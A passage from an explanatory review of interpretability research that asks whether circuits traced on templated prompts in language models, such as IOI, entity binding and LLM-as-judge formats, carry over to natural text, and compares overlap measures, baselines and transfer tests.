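The team reports similar template dependence in Pythia-160M. It also reports it in both models on two other tasks, IOI and one where the model completes a span of years with a later year. These results are harder to weigh. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small contain 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, yet their faithfulness is still off by more than 0.2 on average. The prompts about years all share one sentence frame, so any differences between their circuits must come from the words and numbers inserted into it.

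Sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero during training, makes the model's task circuits smaller. A model with few connections might have to use the same ones for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on small models that another team had trained this way on Python code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to predict what follows "else" and "elif".

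In a sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, circuits from different templates for the quotation-mark task had an average overlap of 0.31, compared with 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. On the second task, the average overlap was 0.39 in both models. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did overlap between the two tasks. The extra sharing could therefore come from components that do several unrelated jobs, rather than from a single procedure for all templates.

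Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express any task in countless ways. If so, engineers who adjust a circuit to improve a model's arithmetic or change what it refuses to do could not be confident about the effect on wordings they hadn't tried. Wu and colleagues' argument assumes that different edges mean different algorithms, but others reply that different circuits may do the same job.

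They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, but somebody would still have to find out which natural sentences belong to the same task as a given template, which is the original question restated.

### Circuits traced from a single prompt

Low overlap between two prompts' circuits doesn't show what the model does differently on each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) try to identify those differences in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They use ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from one run of the model on one prompt, without a contrasting prompt or patching.

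ACC++ begins with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. If one of these is an attention head that attends from "to" to "Mary", the method works out which earlier components caused it to attend there. Before a final normalization, the strength of a head's attention between two positions is

s = xᵀΩy = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y)

where x is the activation at "to", y is the activation at "Mary", and Ω is a matrix that training has fixed for that head. The second form splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a weight σₖ. The head attends strongly when the activation at "to" lies along one direction and the activation at "Mary" lies along its partner.

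Each activation is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so ACC++ can calculate what every component contributes along every direction. It removes the largest contributions one at a time, recalculating the attention after each removal, until the attention to "Mary" falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. ACC++ then repeats the process for the attention heads that sent those signals. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits have 154 edges on average. They are incomplete, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to send a signal.

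#### Three models, three patterns

Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and wording made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that mostly followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, neither name order nor wording explained the groups well. The two name orders tended to separate somewhat, but several groups contained both orders and several wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that this model responds to finer details of the prompt than name order and wording.

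In GPT-2 small, prompts with different name orders differ mainly in the signals that reach Name Mover Head (9,9), which helps explain why name order matters. The head copies the recipient's name to the output for both orders, but the signals that direct its attention point in partly opposite directions.

Their BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes a matching signal at "to", so the Name Mover Head attends to "Kelly". This can't work on an ABBA prompt, where the recipient is the first of the pair, so the Name Mover Head relies on more general signals about parallel structure and repetition.

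A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals by reading the passages where each signal was strongest and proposing what they had in common. Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive. In a larger automated test, the descriptions fitted the strongest passages better than random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B.

The passages come from a large collection of web pages, papers and computer code. For the "second item" signal, they include a variable named "ballY" after one named "ballX", and the protein IRS-2 after IRS-1. So a circuit that is specific to BABA prompts seems to contain a part that the model also uses on quite different text, which gives some support to the general view. But the part isn't useful in every sentence. For example, "Jane then took it from her pocket-book, and gave it to Elizabeth" contains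 no pair of names for it to work on.

#### How different the groups are

Separate groups can still have similar circuits. Franco and colleagues compared typical Pythia-160M circuits for two of the wordings, one about "working at" a place and the other about "commuting to" one. The same heads carried much the same signals in both. The clearest difference was that one head also acted at the second "to" in the commuting prompt, perhaps because the model had to distinguish it from the "to" in "commuting to". Few people would call this adjustment to the wording a new mechanism.

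The groups are more distinct when the team compares the connections between components, and the directions those connections use, than when it compares lists of components. In GPT-2 small, some heads receive nearly identical signals on both name orders, some receive different ones, and in one case different heads receive similar signals. A list of components would not show the change at the Name Mover Head.

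The team also ran IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so reversing the two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did. But in Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language and not by name order.

### Changing the form of the answer

The format of a prompt also includes the kind of answer it calls for. Many developers use language models to grade text, and the grade can depend on how they ask for it. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Google's Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the same question called for a yes or no.

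The team studied five models on five tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same thing, and how positive a Yelp review is. For each task, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for categorical answers, such as yes or no, on the same material. On the grammar task, the two circuits in Gemma-3-12B together involve 17 attention heads. Three are in both circuits, nine are only in the ratings circuit, and five are only in the yes-or-no circuit. The Jaccard index for heads is therefore 0.18, which would normally suggest two different circuits.

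Feldhus and colleagues argue that the shared part computes the judgment and that the other parts turn it into the requested kind of answer. They tested this by recording the shared components' activations on a prompt that the model rated highly, and inserting them into the model's run on a yes-or-no prompt that it would otherwise answer "No". If the shared part computes the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes".

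Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B switched in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. The other models were much less consistent. Gemma-3-27B switched in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in about 5% or fewer on every other task, and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 25%. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the parts that produce the answer, which may not work with activations from a different format. They acknowledge that the shared components may instead work differently in the two formats. For most of the models and tasks, this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

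The Yelp reviews that the models judge are natural text, although the instructions around them are a template. The switch to a positive answer was rarest on these reviews in three of the five models, and even in Qwen2.5-7B it happened in only 66% of cases. The reviews also differ from the other material in length and subject, so naturalness may not be the reason.

### What to compare an overlap with

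An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for two templates means little unless we know how much circuits vary within a single template. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate, like a poll result. An edge's importance varies between prompts, even when researchers calculate it exactly, and the circuit depends on the average over the prompts they used. A small change in that average can add or remove an edge near the cutoff, so two batches of prompts from the same template will give somewhat different circuits. If those circuits have an overlap of 0.9, then 0.5 between templates is a large drop. If their overlap is also 0.5, rewording the prompts has changed the circuit no more than drawing a new batch would.

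Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of a model's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about p / (2 − p). This chance baseline is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.11 for circuits with 20%, so larger circuits have a higher index even if they are unrelated.

Feldhus and colleagues provide both kinds of baseline. They split the data for each task into random halves, traced a circuit on each half, and measured the overlap. In a separate comparison, they kept the data the same and changed the prompt. The milder change only reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The stronger change also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives the Jaccard index for the 100 highest-ranked edges.

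| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording an instruction changes the circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This is right on average, with an overlap of 0.62 for rewording and 0.65 for resampling, but the individual rows vary a good deal in both directions. The comparison is also imperfect, because each half of the data has fewer examples than the full set, which makes its circuit less stable. Wording does have an effect, since the reworded prompts contain the same sentences as the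 originals and the overlap would be 1 if wording made no difference. But the effect is about as large as that of changing all the sentences, which nobody would take as evidence of a second circuit.

Changing the labels reduces overlap more than rephrasing the question does, to an average of 0.42, even though a human reader would consider replacing "Sentence:" with "Input:" a smaller change. Some of the highest-ranked edges evidently depend on the specific words used as labels. Natural text seldom has such labels, so these edges are unlikely to transfer.

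The choice of algorithm can affect overlap more than any of this. When the team traced circuits for the same prompts with a variant of their own method, the average overlap between the two sets of 200 edges was just over 0.4. With ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time, it was 0.03 or less on a sample of ten prompt pairs. Overlap can therefore be near zero even when the prompts are identical, so comparing circuits from different papers provides almost no evidence about the templates they used.

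The result for agreement in GPT-2 small holds up against these baselines. Wu and colleagues used one method throughout, and circuits from the same group of templates overlapped substantially, so neither sampling noise nor the algorithm can explain the near-zero overlap between groups. The two groups depend on different edges, but it is still unclear how much of that difference comes from the format and how much from the position of the noun that controls the verb.

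#### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A researcher can avoid some of these difficulties by running each circuit on the other template's prompts. The results often don't fit neatly with the view that each format has its own circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an IOI prompt for which EAP-IG failed to find a circuit that reproduced GPT-2 small's behavior, although small circuits found on random paraphrases of that prompt did reproduce it. If every wording had its own circuit, the circuits found on paraphrases should have done worse than those found on the prompt itself. This is a single example, but it suggests that some apparent differences between formats arise because the search method failed to find the right circuit.

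In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao ran the test on a larger scale, with 32 variants of four tasks in three models. They counted a failure only when a circuit fell short by more than the noise they measured by resampling the test prompts. Of the 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and seven in neither, so completely separate circuits were rare. A one-way result could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, or that the two mechanisms partly overlap.

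Edge overlap would have been a poor predictor of these outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

Finding one circuit for a more varied set of prompts may not solve the problem, because that circuit could be a combination of separate ones. Rai and colleagues tried this approach with two dissimilar tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes task, and the boxes circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of those circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. A single circuit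 for thousands of natural sentences could be a similar combination, and a high faithfulness score would not rule that out.

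## The case that templates show only part of the mechanism

A mechanism found on templated prompts could be real and also operate in natural text, yet leave much of what the model does there unexplained. On this view, the model has other mechanisms that contribute little until it has more to keep track of, as in longer and messier text. A researcher who uses only short, tidy prompts will miss these mechanisms or mistake them for noise.

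People do something similar. Someone with three books on a shelf can find the right one by remembering that it is in the middle. With two hundred, they remember roughly where it was and then read the spines. An observer who had only watched them use the short shelf would rightly report that they search by position, but wouldn't know that they can also search by title.

If templates show only part of the mechanism, the mechanism found on them should keep contributing as the text becomes more demanding, but its share should fall. If training instead produces general procedures, that mechanism should account for most of the model's behavior on other text too. If each format has its own circuit, a new format should replace it. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found the first pattern in *Mixing Mechanisms* when they gave language models longer lists of people and things to remember.

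### Three ways to look up an answer

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and then the question "What does Tim love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues call each set of linked items, such as Tim and tea, an entity group. They describe three mechanisms that could retrieve the answer.

In the positional mechanism, the model determines that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group. This was the prevailing explanation, and the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs are a version of it.

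With the lexical mechanism, the model uses the name itself to find the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves whatever goes with him, wherever that group is in the list.

With the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer to the answer. This lets it answer "Who loves tea?", where a lexical lookup would fail because it needs information about tea stored at the word "Tim". The model reads from left to right, so it had not reached "tea" when it processed "Tim", but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to the name.

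All three mechanisms produce the same answer to an ordinary question, so the researchers needed a way to make their answers differ. They wrote a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They saved the model's activation at the last token of this prompt and patched it into the same position in the original prompt. They did this at a layer where the model has gathered the information it needs for the lookup but has not yet retrieved the answer.

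| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | nothing the model uses | tea |

One of these outcomes is ambiguous because "pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied the word instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers replaced the second prompt's answer with a word that the original prompt doesn't contain, such as "cod". A patch that copied the answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the original prompt. The model did not output the missing word. It did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so the earlier result was not due to a general tendency to avoid words that aren't in the list.

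### Lists with a middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten templated tasks, with lists of up to 20 entity groups. One task describes objects in boxes, and another describes musicians performing a style of music on an instrument. They tested all nine models on these two tasks, but only Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten, so there is less evidence that the results hold across tasks in the larger models.

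With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost by itself when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to the middle of the list, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered much more. Which of those two mattered more depended on the question. In a clause like "John performed rock music on the piano", the model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism to retrieve the musician, mainly on the lexical mechanism to retrieve the instrument, and on both to retrieve the style.

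The 20% figure understates the importance of position. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but clustered around the group the positional mechanism predicted. For instance, if the patch indicated the ninth group, the model might give an item from the eighth or tenth. Position still influences the answer in the middle of the list, but imprecisely.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives a score to the candidate answer in each group i:

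score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to after the patch. N is a bell curve centered on p with width σ(p). A term like [i = l] equals 1 for group l and 0 for every other group, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favor a single group. The weights come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior. The fitted bell curve is wider when p is in the middle of the list than when it is near either end.

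To test the formula, the team compared its predicted probabilities with the model's actual ones. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon similarity, is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no possible answer in common. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 2B on the music task, averaged over questions about the musician, the style and the instrument.

| Explanation | Similarity to the model |
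|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with position blurred | 0.95 |
| All three mechanisms, with position exact | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The old explanation does worse than guessing because it puts all the probability on one group, so it scores badly whenever the model gives another group more probability. This is partly because it treats position as exact. Blurring the position raises the similarity from 0.44 to 0.76 without adding another mechanism. But the remaining gap is large, and no version that lacks any of the three mechanisms comes close to 0.95 on every kind of question.

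The formula predicts averages over 150 patches for each combination of p, l and r, so it could be less accurate on individual prompts. The patches also force the mechanisms to disagree, which doesn't happen on ordinary prompts. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both pointed to. The old explanation also doesn't always do worse than guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B, exact position scored 0.51 to 0.57 on two tasks, about the same as a uniform guess, although the combined formula still scored 0.92 to 0.95.

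Another method separates position from identity. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes how to recover the directions that attention heads use to match a question with the relevant part of the text. On lists of nine entities, the method finds one set of directions for an entity's position in the list and another for which entity the question is about.

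### Why short lists gave a simpler answer

The positional mechanism is strongest for the first and last items in a list. A list of two has no other items, so the mechanism will explain nearly everything in a study that uses only pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups in two models and found that the mechanism became less effective in the middle as the list grew.

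Longer lists also make longer prompts, so prompt length could have been the real cause. To test this, the team padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the amount of text. The reason may be that the model represents the middle groups less distinctly. Probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's activations, but the activations for middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists.

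Much of the earlier evidence on binding comes from very short lists. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes were mostly applied to passages about two people. The BigToM stories in the study by Prakash and colleagues vary widely in subject, but each has only two possible answers. Their finding that the model looks up answers by position could hold for all of those stories yet poorly predict how the model handles a story with ten candidates.

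Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) and an earlier paper by Prakash and colleagues (2024) had already found a positional mechanism in lists of seven, but it reproduced the models' behavior poorly. Researchers still use pairs, however. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) includes a binding test in which the prompt lists two entities with one attribute each. The researchers subtract the average activation for questions about the first entity, add the average for questions about the second, and check whether the answer switches. This is a sensible way to test whether a model labels the two pairs, but it can't show what happens in the middle of a longer list.

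A model that relies on position alone can fail badly on lists longer than those it was trained on. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small model to answer questions about colored shapes, using text that described at most eight of them. It reached perfect accuracy within that range but only 37.2% on longer lists. Using the patching method from *Mixing Mechanisms*, they found that it bound items almost exclusively by position. They then trained it further on images of the shapes, followed by a mixture of images and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism. An explanation of the original model's perfect performance on lists of up to eight shapes would have been correct, but it would not have extended to lists of twelve.

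Commercial models are trained on far more varied text, so they are less likely to depend on a single shortcut. But the number of items a model can handle varies widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of names, each paired with a task, and asked for the task that went with one name. They measured how many pairs it took for accuracy to fall halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Across 29 models, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list they could test. For five Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, it was only 3 to 6. Interpretability researchers often use Pythia models, which become unreliable on this task when the list is slightly longer than in a typical template.

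Ravulapalli and Chadha also found a different pattern of errors, in which models recalled early items best but had no corresponding advantage for the last ones. In these trials, 256 tokens of unrelated text separated the list from the question, which may have removed the advantage of recency, although the experiment can't confirm this. Strong positional retrieval at both ends of a list may therefore depend partly on how soon the question comes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the positional mechanism was more effective in larger Qwen models, so a study of a small model could identify the right mechanisms but be wrong about how much each contributes in a large one.

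### Filler text and varied wording

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to make their prompts more like ordinary writing. In the first, they wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted them between the entity groups, for example between Ann's ale and Joe's jam. They added up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, or about 10,000 tokens for the whole prompt. They report this test for one model, Gemma-2 2B, on the task about objects in boxes.

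The balance between the mechanisms changed little when padding made the prompt ten times longer. With still more padding, the lexical mechanism weakened, and answers at or near the position indicated by the patch became slightly more common. But the positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. The second half was less affected.

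The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. If the lexical mechanism weakens while positional information becomes less precise, the model has no precise way to find a fact there. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how one small model behaves when the mechanisms disagree. It doesn't show that the same change causes errors on real documents.

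The test is more informative about transfer. All three mechanisms still operated after a large change in the text, which suggests that they are general. However, their relative importance changed, so weights fitted on unpadded lists would have been wrong for padded ones. Researchers can therefore identify real mechanisms from a template but misjudge which ones the model mostly relies on in other text.

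The paper describes the padded prompts as more naturalistic, and their length is closer to that of natural text. But the researchers chose "entity-less" filler, which gave the model nothing new to track. Natural text is almost never like this. The Bennet sisters' conversation, for example, keeps adding people and facts that compete for the same mechanisms, and it refers to people by pronouns and family relationships as well as by name. The padded prompts test whether a model can retrieve a fact from far away, but not whether it can pick out one fact among many related ones.

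In the other attempt, described in the paper's appendix, the researchers varied the wording of the facts themselves. They wrote 12 phrasings each for the boxes and music tasks and chose one at random for each group. An object might be "stored in" a box, "left in" it or have "ended up in" it. Results for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B were essentially the same as before. This rules out that the mechanisms depend on the exact repetition of one clause, a reasonable worry about a list of 20 identical sentences. The change is still a small step toward natural text, because in the examples the paper gives, every phrasing names the object first and the box last, and each fact still has its own clause.

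The order of the groups may be an even bigger obstacle. In all of these prompts, the entities in a list are distinct and each group appears once, so it is clear which group is fourth. In a novel, the same people keep reappearing. Elizabeth could count as one of the first people in the scene or as one of the most recent, and *Mixing Mechanisms* gives no rule for choosing. Either the positional mechanism is more general than the list experiments could reveal, or the model tracks recurring characters some other way.

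### Representations that work only for some inputs

The failure of position in long lists is an example of a more general possibility. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that allows for it. Informally, a network has a world model if its activations contain a simplified description of the situation that produced its input. Their condition can be written as

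g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is a situation, such as Carol living in Italy and Samuel in Japan. The function α turns the situation into text, and f is the part of the network that turns the text into activations. The function φ turns the situation into a simplified description, such as a table of who lives where, and g recovers the same description from the activations. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could compute the description itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. A propositional probe is one attempt to build such a g.

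Li and colleagues call a world model causal if it also determines some aspect of the network's output, and local if all this holds in only some situations. They had in mind a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, which found that a language model represented the state of a small, constrained world described in its input. The model could also process text on any other subject, but there was no evidence that this representation explained anything about how it did so. Li and colleagues speculate that a local world model may be the most that researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

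A researcher who tests only templated passages about two people can't tell a local world model of two-person situations from one that works for any number, because the equation holds for every prompt in the test either way. A circuit's failure can also reveal a boundary, as when the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b fails on sentences with an adverb like "often" just before the verb.

The concept of locality is too permissive if researchers apply it only after seeing the results. Almost any finding is local to some set of inputs, so someone whose probe failed on news stories could exclude them. The proposal to define a task as the set of prompts that engage one circuit is similar. To be useful, a claim of locality has to describe the boundary independently of the result. Another researcher can test a boundary such as "lists of up to three groups", but not "prompts on which the probe works".

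A representation can also be partial without being local. Li and colleagues point to a network trained on the board game Othello, which represents the state of the board but also uses brittle rules of thumb to predict moves. The board representation may be present throughout a game and still explain only some of the network's choices. If a representation is local, a probe's output is meaningless outside the range where the representation holds, but if it is one influence among several, the probe may read it correctly while the model answers on some other basis. Both problems seem to occur in the middle of a long list, where position is harder to read from the activations and has less influence on the answer.

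### What an artificial experiment can establish

Psychologists have long argued about whether experiments in artificial settings reveal anything about ordinary life. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) replies that many experiments have a different purpose. An experimenter may want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Or a theory may predict what should happen in the laboratory, so the laboratory is the right place to test it. Artificial conditions can even make a result more convincing, if an effect appears where one would least expect it.

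Many template studies can use this defense. Before Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit, it was unclear whether anyone could explain a natural behavior of a language model in terms of attention heads with distinct roles. One good example showed that it was possible, and it hardly mattered how often people write sentences about John giving Mary a bottle. The same reasoning applies to *Mixing Mechanisms*. Few people describe twenty friends and their favorite drinks in twenty similar clauses, but one such list can refute the claim that models always retrieve facts by position alone.

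The defense fails when researchers use a demonstration that something can happen to explain what usually happens. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, discusses stereotype threat, the idea that people from negatively stereotyped groups do worse on tests because they are anxious about confirming the stereotype. Inbar argues that even if the effect were large and appeared in every laboratory experiment, researchers couldn't tell from those experiments how much of the difference in real test scores it causes. They would need separate evidence that the laboratory task captures what matters in a real examination. The effect appears to shrink as studies more closely resemble high-stakes tests.

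Template studies with a practical aim have the same problem. An engineer who wants to monitor a deployed model, or to stop it from mixing up two patients in a medical record, needs to know which mechanism determines its answers on natural text. Showing that the model can retrieve facts by position isn't enough, because the record may mention a dozen people, several of them more than once, and the positional mechanism may contribute only a rough guess.

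In *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, a news release from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Mitchell warns that laboratory studies may lose important variables by making life too simple. In research on binding, the number of entities was such a variable. Researchers had good reasons to keep it at two or three, but this excluded the larger numbers at which the lexical and reflexive mechanisms become important.

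Inbar adds that starting in the laboratory can make researchers too confident. Because they control every detail of an experiment, a skilled and persistent researcher can usually find conditions that produce the expected effect. After many such successes, researchers may explain away a failure in the field instead of reconsidering the theory. Template studies carry a similar risk, because researchers can write a new sentence frame in minutes and quickly drop it if the results are untidy. Ten successful replications on frames chosen this way would be much weaker evidence about natural text than they appear.

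## When two different circuits count as the same mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit on a template and another on sentences from news stories, and the two share few edges. Someone who expects template findings to hold generally can say that the model runs one procedure through different components, while someone who thinks each format has its own circuit can cite the small overlap. They might agree about every measurement and still disagree about the conclusion, because they mean different things by "same mechanism".

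### What each kind of sameness requires

Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond. They might perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls function the most important of these. If two circuits perform the same function, then removing each one should, for example, have a similar effect on its model's behavior.

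The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model need not do the same job as head 3 in another, and researchers comparing models have to examine what the heads do. Within one model, each number refers to the same head on every prompt, so it is easy to compare only the lists of components and not check what each component does.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is not enough |
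|---|---|---|
| The same components matter | Ablating them does similar damage on both kinds of text, and more than ablating an unrelated circuit | The components appear in both circuits |
| The model represents the same variable in the same directions | Activations from one kind of text, inserted into the other, change the answer as predicted | A probe works on both |
| The model follows the same procedure | Answers change in the same way under interventions on which rival procedures disagree | The model answers correctly on both |

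### Twenty shared edges

Suppose two templates each yield a circuit of 100 edges in a model with 10,000 edges, and the circuits share 20 edges. Together they have 180 distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 20/180, or 0.11. Two random circuits of this size would share about one edge.

Suppose either of two groups of heads can, on its own, carry the signal that a name has occurred before to the end of the prompt. Many search methods delete edges one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. Such a method removes whichever group it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keeps the second group because the output now depends on it. A tiny difference between the templates could decide which group is kept. The circuit found on each template might then reproduce the model's behavior on the other template's prompts about as well as on its own.

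An index of 0.11 could equally describe two unrelated procedures that share 20 edges for routine work, such as recognizing that a word is a name. Each circuit should then fail on the other's prompts, so a transfer test can distinguish these cases when overlap alone can't.

Low overlap occurs in a real model, GPT-2 small. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for parts of the model that could solve the IOI task alone, penalizing reuse of edges they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored the right name higher on every test prompt. They share 96 of 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap index of 0.04. Random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Both searches were for the same task, so a change of format can't explain the low overlap.

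However, these results may reflect the search method more than the model. The search accepts any set of edges that gives the right answers when all other edges are set to zero, which never happens in normal use. It even found a solution with only three edges. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges were still in place. So the second set can solve the task alone but doesn't work as an independent backup in the full model. Either the 96 edges shared by both sets are essential or the thousands of other edges interfere.

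In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Showing that a circuit reproduces the behavior is therefore not enough to identify one mechanism.

### Rare words and common words

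The token-frequency study by Bayat Makou and colleagues applies the transfer test on a large scale. Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten fillers, and then the same five words again. The model has to supply the target.

All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture that reflects how often each word occurs in the training data. The team matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. For each of these five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of words and used ACDC to search for a circuit on each. They did this in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

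To find out what the differing edges do, the team started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the further edges found for one condition and measured how much accuracy rose there and elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the same condition

If the extra edges for rare words did something that only rare words need, they would help much less with common words. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on average in their own condition and by 0.733 in the others, which gives an efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges added only 0.01.

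| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.97 |

Circuits found in different frequency bands overlap only slightly less than circuits found by repeating the search within one band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on words from another draw as on the words used to find it.

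The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words got 92% of the prompts with common words right, but circuits for common words got only 72% of the prompts with rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, but a circuit found on common words can still leave out connections that matter for rarer words, which are plentiful in natural text.

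The team also copied activations at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. The swaps worked best late in the model, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the activation may already contain the answer. They therefore show that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the same procedure to reach that answer.

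#### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The result of a transfer test depends on how much of the model the test keeps active. Suppose an attention head has edges to 50 later components and the search has selected two of them. An edge-level test keeps only those two edges, while a source-level test keeps all 50 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

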